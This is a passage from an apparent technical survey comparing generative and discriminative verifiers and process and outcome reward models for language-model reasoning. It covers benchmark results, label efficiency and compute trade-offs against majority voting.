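Zhang and colleagues also tested verifiers on two puzzles: sorting a list of words alphabetically and joining the last letters of the words. A program wrote the training checks, so they contained no mistakes. The verifiers trained on lists of two to four words, then judged solutions for lists of five or six. GenRM raised accuracy from 5% to 45.3%, close to what a perfect verifier would achieve. Mistakes in the training checks may therefore be one limit on GenRM's performance in mathematics.

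### ThinkPRM against a PRM with 90 times the labels

Khalifa and colleagues compared ThinkPRM with a discriminative PRM that they built from the same R1-Distill models. ThinkPRM did better in nearly every test, even though they trained it on about 8,000 step labels and the discriminative PRM on 712,000.

| Test | Number of problems | ThinkPRM's lead |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 2,000 in the two hardest parts | up to 8 F1 points |
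| MATH-500, choosing among finished solutions | 100 | level or ahead at every number of solutions |
| MATH-500, guiding the solver step by step | 100 | about 5 points |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | ahead |
| GPQA-Diamond physics (doctoral-level questions) | 86 | 8 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 200 | 4.5 points |

ThinkPRM-14B scored 87.3 on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench and 85.7 on the Omni-MATH part, compared with 74.3 and 71.1 for PRM-72B. ThinkPRM-14B's scores appear to come from an easier task, in which the verifier had to say whether a solution was correct but didn't have to find its first wrong step. Random guessing scores 39.1 and 32.7 on this version, which would be very unlikely if the guess also had to name the step.

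The other tests are small. The lead in physics is about seven questions, and it appeared with 32 solutions per question, where the discriminative PRM's accuracy had dropped sharply. The lead in programming is nine problems.

Khalifa and colleagues probably also hurt the discriminative PRM's results by using the last step's score as the score for the whole solution. The last step can get a perfect score even in a wrong solution, as in the flamingo example. In Qwen's tests of a PRM trained on human labels, using the lowest step score beat using the last one by 0.9 points. That difference wouldn't explain an 8-point lead, but it could matter where the two verifiers are close.

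ThinkPRM's advantage was mostly on harder problems, meaning levels 3 to 5 out of 5 in MATH-500 and the three hardest of four groups in physics. This matches the pattern in GenRM's results.

### GenPRM-7B against Qwen's PRMs

Zhao and colleagues compared GenPRM with the Qwen PRMs on the full ProcessBench task of finding the first wrong step. The table of F1 scores includes their version of GenPRM-7B that gives a one-word verdict on each step without writing anything first.

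| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenPRM-7B, one word | 63.9 | 65.8 | 54.5 | 55.9 | 60.0 |
| PRM-7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| GenPRM-7B, one check | 78.7 | 80.3 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| PRM-72B | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| GenPRM-7B, eight checks | 81.0 | 85.7 | 78.4 | 76.8 | 80.5 |

GenPRM-7B beats PRM-72B, a model ten times its size, only when it checks each step eight times. With one check per step, it loses by 3.1 points. On GSM8K, a set of everyday word problems, both Qwen PRMs beat it even when it uses eight checks, possibly because GenPRM trained only on competition problems from MATH.

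With a single written check, the full GenPRM scores 15.2 points higher than the one-word version. Both were trained on the same 23,000 samples and use the same language modelling head, so neither the data nor the output layer can explain the difference.

Yet PRM-7B doesn't write anything either, and it scores only 1.7 points below GenPRM-7B with one check. When Zhang and colleagues reran GenPRM-7B for their GPRM paper, it scored 74.3, reducing the lead to 0.8 points. Both verifiers are based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but PRM-7B had about 344,000 training samples, 15 times as many as GenPRM. Writing seems to help a great deal when training data is scarce, and a discriminative PRM seems able to make up most of the difference with enough good data.

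### When explanations don't help

ScalePRM reports the opposite result. Rahman and colleagues trained two verifiers from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one that lists a verdict for every step and one that explains each verdict before giving it. They prepared the training data in five ways, and each time the verifier without explanations scored higher on ProcessBench, by between 1.6 and 4.1 points.

The base model is a likely reason. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct is an ordinary instruction-tuned model, like the ones in StepWiser that gained nothing from imitating written checks. If a verifier writes poor explanations, they may lead it to the wrong verdict.

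But a base model trained for reasoning can't be strictly necessary, because GenRM started from ordinary Gemma models and still gained from writing explanations. GenRM averaged 32 checks, which helps cancel out bad ones, though on college mathematics even a single check beat the discriminative verifier. The amount of data may also matter, since Rahman and colleagues used about 63,000 training examples, enough for a verifier to learn a lot without explanations.

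### Four kinds of verifier across 14 subjects

Most of these studies either change both the form of the verdict (discriminative or generative) and what it covers (outcome or process) at the same time, or test only one of the two. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained all four combinations from the same base models in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*.

They began with mathematics, using the human labels in PRM800K and base models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The verifiers chose among 16 solutions to each GSM8K or MATH problem. The generative verifiers did better than the discriminative ones, and the generative outcome model was slightly ahead of the generative process model. Among the discriminative verifiers, the process model beat the outcome model, and the smaller outcome model did worse than majority voting. The discriminative process model's advantage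 agrees with Lightman and colleagues' results on step labels, and the generative verifiers' advantage agrees with the GenRM and ThinkPRM papers.

The ranking of the verifiers changed on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law, history, health and engineering as well as mathematics. Lee and colleagues trained 14B verifiers on solutions to 5,750 questions and tested them on 2,063 others. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when each verifier chose among 16 solutions. The generative verifiers averaged the results of ten checks per solution.

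| Solver | Voting | Discriminative outcome | Discriminative process | Generative outcome | Generative process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |
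| Average | 59.1 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 65.5 |

The generative outcome model was the most accurate with every solver, beating the next-best kind of verifier by 3.6 points on average. The two discriminative verifiers were equally accurate. The generative process model was 1.6 points behind the discriminative outcome model when choosing among four solutions and 1.1 behind with eight, but with 16 it was as accurate on average as both discriminative verifiers. Lee and colleagues conclude that it is "not competitive", which is fair only in comparison with the generative outcome model.

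The same verifiers then judged solutions from three other benchmarks without further training. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the generative outcome model again did best. On medical and legal exam questions (MedQA and LEXam), both generative verifiers clearly beat the discriminative ones. The generative process model did about as well as the generative outcome model on solutions from one of the two solvers in that test.

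These experiments were more carefully controlled than most. Lee and colleagues averaged the main results over five training runs and found the same pattern with two other base models, although all three base models had learned to reason at length. They trained every verifier by imitation or classification, so their results don't show how generative process models would do after reinforcement learning, which helped StepWiser a lot.

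### Why did the generative process model do worse?

Lee and colleagues blame noisy step labels and long solutions in which the solver corrects itself. Their own tests support this only in part.

The labels are an obvious possible cause because their source changed along with the subjects. Human annotators labelled the steps in the mathematics experiment. For MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labelled them. It was given the right answer and told to mark a step bad if it was wrong, hard to verify or off-topic. To test the effect of noise, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K. The discriminative process model got much worse, but the generative one was not affected much.

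They also had a different model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, relabel the MMLU-Pro steps, and replaced about 60% of the labels. With 16 solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised the discriminative process model's accuracy by 1.0 points and the generative one's by 0.6. The generative process model had been 5.8 points behind the generative outcome model, so noisy labels probably aren't its main problem. (Gemini's labels may have errors of their own, of course.)

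Another possible cause is the filter on the training checks. QwQ-32B wrote the checks, and the filter kept one for the process model only if its verdicts matched the step labels up to the first error. Checks of long solutions are less likely to pass. If QwQ agreed with each label 90% of the time, independently across steps, the filter would keep 66% of the checks on error-free four-step solutions but only 21% of those on error-free 15-step solutions.

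The filter kept 51.1% of the checks for the outcome model and 28.0% for the process model, leaving 171,780 training checks for the outcome model and 94,156 for the process model. The solutions it kept for the process model were also too short. On average, their lengths would have to shift by about 3.1 steps to match those of the test solutions, compared with 0.5 for the outcome model. The process model did worst in the subjects where this mismatch was largest.

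Lee and colleagues then relaxed the filter so that it kept 45.5% of the checks, or about 153,000. This cut the length mismatch to 2.0 steps, but accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. The smaller training set therefore can't explain much of the gap, and the length mismatch looks less important than the correlation suggested.

Long solutions could also cause trouble at test time, because every step gives a process model another chance to make a mistake. Lee and colleagues try to prove this. For a solution with $T$ steps, let $\Delta$ be the error in the logarithm of the process model's score. Their lower bound is

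$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the least average variance of the error at one step. Errors at steps more than $k$ apart are uncorrelated, and $\rho$ limits how much nearby errors can cancel. If each step adds an independent error of 0.1 to the logarithm, the typical total error is 0.2 after four steps and 0.5 after 25. The corresponding bound for an outcome model doesn't depend on $T$.

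The proof is correct, but it doesn't settle much, because it assumes that an outcome model's error doesn't grow with length. It also assumes that the step scores are multiplied together, but in the experiments the discriminative process model used the minimum step score, and the generative one wrote its check and then gave a single probability for the whole solution.

Both process models fell behind the outcome models as solutions got longer. Across the 14 subjects, the generative process model's gain over voting was smaller where solutions were longer on average (a correlation of −0.61). For the discriminative process model, the correlation was close to zero (−0.06). The outcome models' correlations were positive (0.32 and 0.40), but chance could easily produce values of that size with only 14 subjects.

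To study self-correction, Lee and colleagues use ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer. They call these "aha" solutions and find that process models do especially badly on them. These 521 solutions, 15.3% of the 3,400 in ProcessBench, are the same ones Qwen's team used to test whether PRMs notice bad reasoning. Qwen's team counted finding the wrong step as a success, whereas Lee and colleagues count rejecting the solution as a failure because its final answer is right.

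Some of these solutions recover from an early mistake, but others reach the right answer by luck, and the test doesn't separate the two. A process model may therefore score low because it correctly rejects the lucky solutions. But the outcome models' scores dropped sharply when Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, so those models weren't merely recognizing right answers.

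The difference in training goals may explain more than noise or length. On MMLU-Pro, the outcome models learned to predict whether the final answer matched the key, which is what accuracy after selection measures. The process models learned to reject a solution at its first bad step, but with ten options per question, some badly reasoned solutions will still end on the right answer. In the mathematics experiment, the outcome models had the stricter goal of predicting whether every step was correct according to the human labels, and the generative outcome model was only slightly ahead. Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, the reversal came largely from the labels and not from the change of subject.

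### How many labels does each kind need?

Generative verifiers need fewer labels. Khalifa and colleagues trained four versions of their 14B discriminative PRM, on 1,000, 10,000, 50,000 and 98,000 solutions. The generative ThinkPRM-14B, trained on 1,000 written checks, scored higher on ProcessBench than all of them. Lee and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained verifiers on one subject at a time, with at most 500 questions. The discriminative verifiers did much worse than when they were trained on all 14 subjects, while the generative ones did only slightly worse and improved in some subjects.

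However, a written check contains far more information than a label, and a teacher model has to produce it. ThinkPRM's 1,000 checks came from QwQ-32B-Preview, which is larger than any model in the main comparison and had itself gone through expensive training. The count of 8,000 labels does not reflect the extra information or the teacher's size and training.

GenPRM's figure of 23,000 samples leaves out even more computation. Zhao and colleagues sampled up to 2,048 solutions to each of 7,500 problems, then had a model complete each solution 32 to 128 times from every step, compared with eight times for Qwen. Running the teacher model took further computation. GenPRM is a good choice for someone with few labels but plenty of computing power.

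Light training may also be part of the reason that ThinkPRM transfers well to physics and programming. A model trained on 1,000 mathematics examples is less likely to lose its general abilities than one trained on 98,000. Khalifa and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained ThinkPRM on 65,000 checks. It got better on MATH-500 but worse outside mathematics.

In Lee and colleagues' tests on medical and legal questions, the generative verifiers did better than the discriminative ones, even though all four verifiers learned from the same pool of solutions. These results are therefore better evidence that writing itself helps with transfer.

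### A newer comparison on a broader test

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested GPRM and several earlier verifiers on PRMBench, which covers nine kinds of faults. Some are outright errors, and others are redundant or circular steps. The table shows the scores for three groups of faults and the overall score.

| Verifier | Form of verdict | Simplicity | Soundness | Sensitivity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
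| PRM-7B | Number | 52.1 | 71.0 | 75.5 | 65.5 |
| GenPRM-7B | Written | 56.1 | 71.8 | 77.0 | 67.4 |
| GPRM-14B | Written | 67.2 | 77.6 | 80.2 | 74.6 |

The discriminative PRM falls furthest behind in the "simplicity" group, which covers redundant and circular steps. On soundness, which is closer to correctness, GenPRM-7B leads PRM-7B by only 0.8 points, the same small lead it had when Zhang and colleagues retested it on ProcessBench. A generative verifier may catch redundant steps better because it can compare a step with earlier ones in words, but Qwen's labels also didn't cover whether a step was necessary, which could explain some of the gap.

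A smaller, 4-billion-parameter version of GPRM scored 73.9 overall, so size doesn't explain GPRM's lead over the 7B verifiers. But GPRM also reads the steps after the one it is judging and was trained with reinforcement learning, so its results show how well a recent generative verifier can do, not how much of the improvement comes from writing out its reasoning.

On ProcessBench, the 4B version averaged 74.3, just above PRM-7B's 73.5. It scored 9.3 points lower than PRM-7B on GSM8K and 8.8 points higher on Omni-MATH. GenPRM-7B shows the same pattern, as does the 14B version against PRM-72B. So PRM-7B is better at finding errors in easy word problems, while these generative verifiers are better at finding them in olympiad problems, a difference that an average score can hide.

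## Which gives more correct answers for the same computing budget?

With a small or moderate computing budget, it is usually best to write more solutions and vote, guiding the vote with a discriminative score, which takes little computing to produce. Written checks give more correct answers at larger budgets, once extra solutions have mostly stopped helping. The accuracy comparisons above couldn't show this because they left out the computing used for checking.

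### Why reading is cheap and writing is expensive

A language model with $P$ parameters performs roughly $2P$ FLOPs per token, whether it reads the token or writes it. When it reads a finished solution, the processor can work on all the tokens together. When it writes, each token depends on the ones before it, so the processor needs a separate pass for every token and has to fetch the model's weights from memory each time. Writing 1,000 tokens therefore takes much longer than reading 1,000, even with a similar number of FLOPs.

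A generative verifier also processes more tokens. It reads the solution, as a discriminative verifier does, and then writes a check that may be longer than the solution.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, reduced this to a simple formula. Suppose one model writes $S$ solutions of $T$ tokens each and then checks every solution $V$ times, and a check is $\lambda$ times as long as a solution. The total is $2PT(S + \lambda SV)$ FLOPs. Dividing by $2PT$, the cost of writing one solution, gives

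$$C = S(1+\lambda V).$$

Majority voting has no checks, so it uses $S$ units of compute, where one unit generates one solution. If GenRM runs its default of 32 checks on each of 16 solutions, and each check is twice as long as a solution, it uses 16 × (1 + 2 × 32) = 1,040 units. The same compute would allow majority voting over 1,040 solutions.

The result depends a lot on $\lambda$. Singhi and colleagues set it to 2 for their trained verifiers because they allowed up to 2,048 tokens for a check and 1,024 for a solution, so it is a ratio of limits, not measured lengths. If checks were only as long as solutions, the same example would come to 528. The formula also leaves out the compute needed to read each solution before checking it, but this is small because all 32 checks can share one reading.

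### How much computing do written checks need to beat voting?

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote up to 256 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems. A copy of the model, trained on checks written by GPT-4o, checked each solution up to 32 times. The final answer came from the solution with the highest average score.

The verifier matched voting with a quarter as many solutions, but needed 8 times as much computing when checking was included. Voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions. The verifier eventually beat voting's best result by 3.8%, but this took 128 times as much computing, equivalent to generating about 16,000 solutions per problem. The gain was at most five problems out of 128.

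Singhi and colleagues repeated the test with other models and benchmarks. The table shows computing as a multiple of the amount voting needed to reach its best result.

| Solver and verifier | Benchmark (problems) | Computing to match voting | Best gain over voting | Computing for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to verify | MATH (128) | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained to verify | MATH (128) | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
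| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH (128) | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to verify | AIME 2024 (30) | 16× | nearly double | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 (30) | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | GPQA-Diamond (64) | not given | 2.5% | 256× |

The individual figures are rough, since a 2.5% gain on 30 problems is less than one problem. But in every row, voting is ahead at low budgets and the verifier is ahead at high ones.

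Better verifiers lower the crossover point. On MATH, the trained Llama-3.1-8B verifier needed as little as one-sixteenth of the computing that the same model needed with only a prompt. Good results usually took at least 32 checks per solution, which suggests that single checks were noisy. A more reliable verifier would need fewer checks. QwQ-32B, the only model in the table that reasons at length, needed the least extra computing.

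The gains were largest on hard problems. On level 5 of MATH, the hardest level, the verifier's success rate was up to 30% higher than voting's in relative terms (a rise from 40% to 52% would be a 30% gain). This makes sense because voting misses the right answer when it is in the minority, which happens more often on hard problems.

Someone who does pay for written checks still has to divide the budget between solutions and checks. Singhi and colleagues found the best division at each budget and fitted a power law. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best number of solutions grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of checks per solution as $C^{0.39}$. With ten times the budget, the solver should write 3.7 times as many solutions and the verifier should check each one 2.5 times as often. The exponents were 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B. (The cost is roughly proportional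 to solutions times checks, so the two exponents should add up to about 1. They add up to 0.96, 1.07 and 1.12, so the fits are only approximate.)

Part of the generative verifier's disadvantage may come from the selection rule. Singhi and colleagues used best-of-N, which can pick a wrong answer because a single solution scored high by chance. They also compared written checks only with voting, not with a discriminative verifier, which uses much less compute than either 32 written checks or hundreds of extra solutions.

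### Adding a cheap score to the vote

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) made that missing comparison in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*. Their solver was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model. Their discriminative verifier had only 1.5 billion parameters, and they trained it with a ranking loss like the one for Qwen's outcome model. The verifier reads only the solver's final write-up, because including the long reasoning before it made the verifier's choices worse.

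The table shows accuracy with 32 solutions per problem. LiveBench Math is another set of mathematics problems.

| Answer chosen by | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, one attempt | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority voting | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted voting | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

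On AIME 2025, this verifier scored 5.8 points below voting when used for best-of-N selection, but combining its scores with the vote improved on voting alone.

Weighted voting sums the scores behind each answer, while pessimistic verification, the rule that Shi and Jin used with Heimdall, averages them and penalizes rare answers. With one score per solution, the rule picks the answer $a$ with the highest value of

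$$\bar r_a - \alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a+1},$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the average score of the $n_a$ solutions ending in $a$, and $N$ is the total number of solutions. Montgomery and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5.

Suppose a solver writes 32 solutions to the octagon problem, whose correct answer is 20, and all solutions that reach the same answer get the same score.

| Final answer | Solutions | Score of each | Weighted vote | Penalty | Pessimistic score |
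|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 (wrong) | 20 | 0.30 | 6.00 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 20 (right) | 6 | 0.90 | 5.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 40 (wrong) | 5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.29 | −0.19 |
| 56 (wrong) | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.08 |

Majority voting returns 28, and best-of-32 returns 56 because of one mistaken score. Weighted voting also returns 28, since twenty poor scores add up to more than six good ones. Only pessimistic verification returns 20.

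It's just as easy to build an example that favors weighted voting. In the earlier octagon example with eight solutions, weighted voting still chose the right answer, 20, when the only solution ending in 40 mistakenly got 0.95. Pessimistic verification would choose 40, giving it 0.43 and 20 only 0.41, because with just eight solutions the penalty on an answer that appears once is only 0.52. In the experiments, the two rules were never more than 0.6 points apart.

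The constant $\alpha$ determines how much weight the verifier's scores get. At zero, only the average score matters, and at very large values the rule becomes majority voting. Montgomery and colleagues think a lower value, like Shi and Jin's 0.1, suits a stronger verifier with many checks per solution, because its average score is more reliable.

The improvement over voting is small. On AIME 2025 it is 2.5 points, or less than one problem out of 30. The paper's 0.5-point margin of error covers only the random choice of 32 solutions from a pool of 128, not the choice of problems. Better evidence is that both combined rules beat voting on all four benchmarks, which have 596 questions in total.

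### When do written checks overtake the cheap score?

Montgomery and colleagues used Heimdall as the generative verifier and applied the pessimistic rule to it too, so neither verifier had to rely on best-of-N. The table gives the average computation in FLOPs and the average time for one AIME 2025 problem with 32 solutions. They measured the times on a single Nvidia H100 GPU, and the FLOPs for two checks are twice their figure for one check.

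| Task | FLOPs | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,434 |
| Scoring them with the discriminative verifier | 0.04 × 10¹⁶ | 1.66 |
| Checking each once with Heimdall | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | not given |
| Checking each twice with Heimdall | 6.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3,424 |

Scoring adds 2% to the FLOPs spent on writing solutions, while a single round of written checks adds over 150%. Scoring takes less than two seconds, while two rounds of written checks take 57 minutes.

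With one check per solution, Heimdall never matched the discriminative verifier within the 128 solutions tested. With two checks per solution, its best setting, it overtook the discriminative verifier at a budget of 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs per problem, or 22.5 minutes of elapsed time.

Based on the compute figures in the table, 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs is enough for about 35 solutions with discriminative scores, or eight or nine solutions with two written checks each. The two methods perform equally well at this budget. At larger budgets, adding more solutions improves the vote only a little, and checking the existing ones better helps more.

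The discriminative method's lead of up to 15.3 points, reported in the paper's abstract, comes from a budget of 13.8 minutes. The published timings suggest that the lead is so large because Heimdall had only one solution to choose from. Writing one solution and checking it twice takes 825 seconds, or 13.8 minutes, and in the same time the solver could write 16 solutions for the discriminative verifier. At 15.7 minutes, about enough for four solutions with two checks each, the lead was only 2.8 points. Four solutions take barely longer than one because the GPU writes them in parallel. The leads at equal FLOPs, 6.1 points at 5 × 10¹⁵ and 2.5 points at 10¹⁶, are more representative.

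The case for written checks is strong at high budgets. Shi and Jin tested Heimdall on AIME 2025 with the same solver, which scored 54.2% with a single attempt. Heimdall raised this to 70.0% with 16 times the computing, only slightly above the 66.6% that Montgomery and colleagues got from plain voting over 32 solutions. With a still larger budget, Heimdall reached 83.3%, far above the 69.1% of the best discriminative method with 32 solutions.

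### How much of the cost gap is model size?

One round of Heimdall's checks takes about 76 times as many FLOPs as one round of discriminative scores, and most of this gap appears to come from Heimdall's larger size rather than from writing out its checks. Heimdall has 32 billion parameters, while the discriminative verifier has 1.5 billion. FLOPs per token are roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so size alone accounts for a factor of about 21. The remaining factor of about 3.6 (76 / 21) comes from the extra tokens that Heimdall processes.

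A 32B discriminative verifier would therefore add about 43% to the compute used to write the solutions (2% multiplied by 21). A 1.5B generative verifier that wrote checks as long as Heimdall's would add only about 7%, but it might not check very well, since writing out a check barely helped the 1.5B verifier in the StepWiser experiments.

Model size explains less of the difference in time. Two rounds of written checks take about 2,000 times as long as scoring, so one round takes about 1,000 times as long. If time also grew in proportion to model size, the size difference would still leave a factor of almost 50 unexplained. That factor comes from writing tokens one after another, which adds a delay that FLOP counts don't measure.

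Montgomery and colleagues compared a small discriminative verifier with a large generative one. The small verifier did better, which is useful to know for someone with a limited budget. But because the models differed in size, the experiment doesn't show whether a model of a given size works better as a discriminative or a generative verifier.

### What does training add?

The verifier is trained once but checks solutions to every problem, so training matters less the more problems there are. Montgomery and colleagues trained the 1.5B discriminative verifier with little compute, making one pass through 11,420 groups of ten solutions on four GPUs. Training on a text takes about three times as many FLOPs as scoring it, so based on the compute they used for scoring, training took roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Their solver would use about as much to write 32 solutions to each of 220 AIME problems.

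Producing the training data took more work, because it required collecting one solution from each of ten models for each of 32,000 problems, or 320,000 solutions in all. A user would generate the same number by sampling 32 solutions to each of 10,000 problems, although several of the ten models were much smaller than the 32B solver.

Training a generative verifier also requires written checks. Singhi and colleagues had GPT-4o write four checks for each of four solutions to 7,500 problems, or 120,000 checks before filtering. ThinkPRM took only hours to train by imitation, while StepWiser took weeks of labelling and reinforcement learning, so the time required seems to depend more on the training method than on whether the verifier writes.

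### Checking only when the solutions disagree

If every solution to a problem ends in the same answer, no verifier can change the result, so checking the solutions wastes computation. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, reduced computation by skipping the check in these cases. They had small solvers with 4 to 12 billion parameters write four solutions to each problem. When the answers differed, they gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b one solution for each distinct answer in a single prompt. It either picked one or declined, in which case they kept the majority answer.

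Half of the test problems were originals from the benchmarks and half were altered versions. JEEBench contains questions from an Indian engineering entrance examination.

| Benchmark | Voting over four | With the checker | At least one of four right | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.5 | 94.1 | 94.5 | 21% |
| MATH-500 | 56.4 | 66.0 | 68.8 | 49% |
| JEEBench (mathematics) | 24.0 | 36.7 | 41.8 | 69% |

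The checker recovered most of the available gain with fewer tokens than three extra solutions would take. Token counts are a fair measure of compute here because gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters per token, about as many as the small solvers have.

Agrawal and colleagues didn't test voting with the same total number of tokens. They found that the fourth solution had added only 0.6 to 1.4 points, so three more would be unlikely to close gaps of 5.6 to 12.7 points. They also didn't have gpt-oss-120b solve the original problems itself, which might have worked even better because it is a much stronger model than the solvers. This test would have been meaningless on the altered problems, because they had kept only the ones that gpt-oss-120b solved correctly.

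The scheme saves less computation on hard problems. All four solutions agreed on 74% of GSM8K problems but on only 10% of JEEBench problems. When they agreed on JEEBench, the shared answer was wrong 46% of the time, and the scheme accepted it without checking.

Agrawal and colleagues also worked out how reliable a check must be before it should overturn a vote. On their development problems, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time, or odds of about 3.5 to 1. An answer with a single vote was right 9.7% of the time, or odds of about 0.11 to 1. Choosing the single-vote answer is therefore justified only if the checker is at least 32 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. When the votes split two, one and one, a factor of about 10 is enough, and for a tie the checker only needs to be more likely to approve a right answer than a wrong one.

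These gains came from free-form checks. The team had designed a more structured check, in which the checker quotes each fact from the problem and marks whether the solution uses it correctly. This check used more tokens and gained less (5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points), mainly because the checker too often rejected every solution.

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate pipeline, which rewrites a solution as a series of small steps, has language models judge each step and returns an answer only if the steps pass. On 100 GPQA questions, it wrote about 45,000 tokens per question, roughly the length of eight or nine solutions. The paper compared it with voting over eight solutions, where an answer was returned only when enough of them agreed. Each method answered 35% of the time. The pipeline's answers were right 87.6% of the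 time and voting's 82.9%, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −8.2 to 18.5 points, so the test doesn't show which is better.

### Spending more on harder problems

Sampling the same number of solutions for every problem wastes computing on easy ones and may not be enough for hard ones. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters*, sorted MATH problems into five levels of difficulty and chose the best search method for each level. At some budgets this matched best-of-N with about a quarter of the computing. However, they estimated difficulty from 2,048 solutions per problem and didn't count the computing this took, so users can't yet get that saving.

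A process model can also direct computing within a single solution. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) reports a system that calls its verifier mainly at steps where the right continuation is unclear. The system solved 55.2% of MATH problems with an average of 44.8 verifier calls, compared with 51.8% for beam search and 42.4% for best-of-N, which each used 64 calls. The call counts exclude the solver's own computing.

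*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to guide a solver during generation. The solver proposes up to five versions of each step, one at a time. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B estimates whether the proposed step is correct, and a second model, trained on Monte Carlo labels, estimates whether the solution can still reach the correct answer. In the basic version, the system accepts the step with a probability equal to the product of the two estimates, so estimates of 0.9 and 0.5 give a 45% chance of acceptance. The system generates several complete solutions this way and takes a majority vote on their answers.

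Random acceptance keeps the solutions varied, whereas the greedy search that Qwen's team tried always follows the top score. Fadeeva and colleagues report higher average accuracy than weighted voting and beam search, with fewer tokens from the solver. But their main solver has 1.5 billion parameters and each of the two guides has 7 billion, so counting only the solver's tokens leaves out much of the computing.

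### Cheap scores first, expensive checks second

The two methods can also be combined by using a discriminative score to choose which solutions get a written check. Suppose that writing and scoring a solution takes 1 unit of compute and checking it takes 1.5, close to the ratio for Heimdall. Suppose also that a fifth of the solutions get a high score, and that 60% of these are correct, compared with 5% of the rest.

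If the system checks every solution, each one takes 2.5 units of compute in total. Since 16% of all solutions are right, finding a right one takes 2.5 / 0.16, or 15.6 units on average. If the system checks only the high-scoring solutions, the average per solution drops to 1.3 units. The system then finds a right solution in only 12% of cases, because it discards some right ones. Even so, finding a right one takes 1.3 / 0.12, or 10.8 units on average, which is 31% less compute than checking every solution.

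Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, prove that the cheapest strategy always has this form. Let $h(R)$ be the probability that a solution with score $R$ passes the check, and let $c_g$ and $c_v$ be the costs of writing and checking. The system should check a solution only if $h(R)$ is above the threshold $\tau$ that satisfies

$$c_v\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(h(R)-\tau,\,0)\big] = \tau\,c_g.$$

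In the example, $\tau$ is about 0.14, so a solution with a 60% chance of passing is worth checking and one with a 5% chance is not.

In practice, nobody knows these probabilities in advance. Dughmi and colleagues' method generates a few solutions, checks the highest-scoring ones, and increases how many it generates and checks until one passes. It assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. On problems from the HMMT, a mathematics tournament, it used 2.9 times less computation on average than the most efficient fixed plan with the same success rate. Both found a right answer to every problem for which the solver had written one. With the same average amount of computation as the method, the best fixed plan succeeded in 74.4% of trials.

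A score that takes little compute can also be enough to decide the clear cases. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) sets two thresholds on this score. The system accepts solutions above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest to a verifier that uses more compute. It also sends that verifier a few clear cases, chosen at random, and uses the results to adjust the thresholds. On the hardest MATH problems, this gave 60% accuracy with 2 calls to that verifier per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 calls when it checked every solution.

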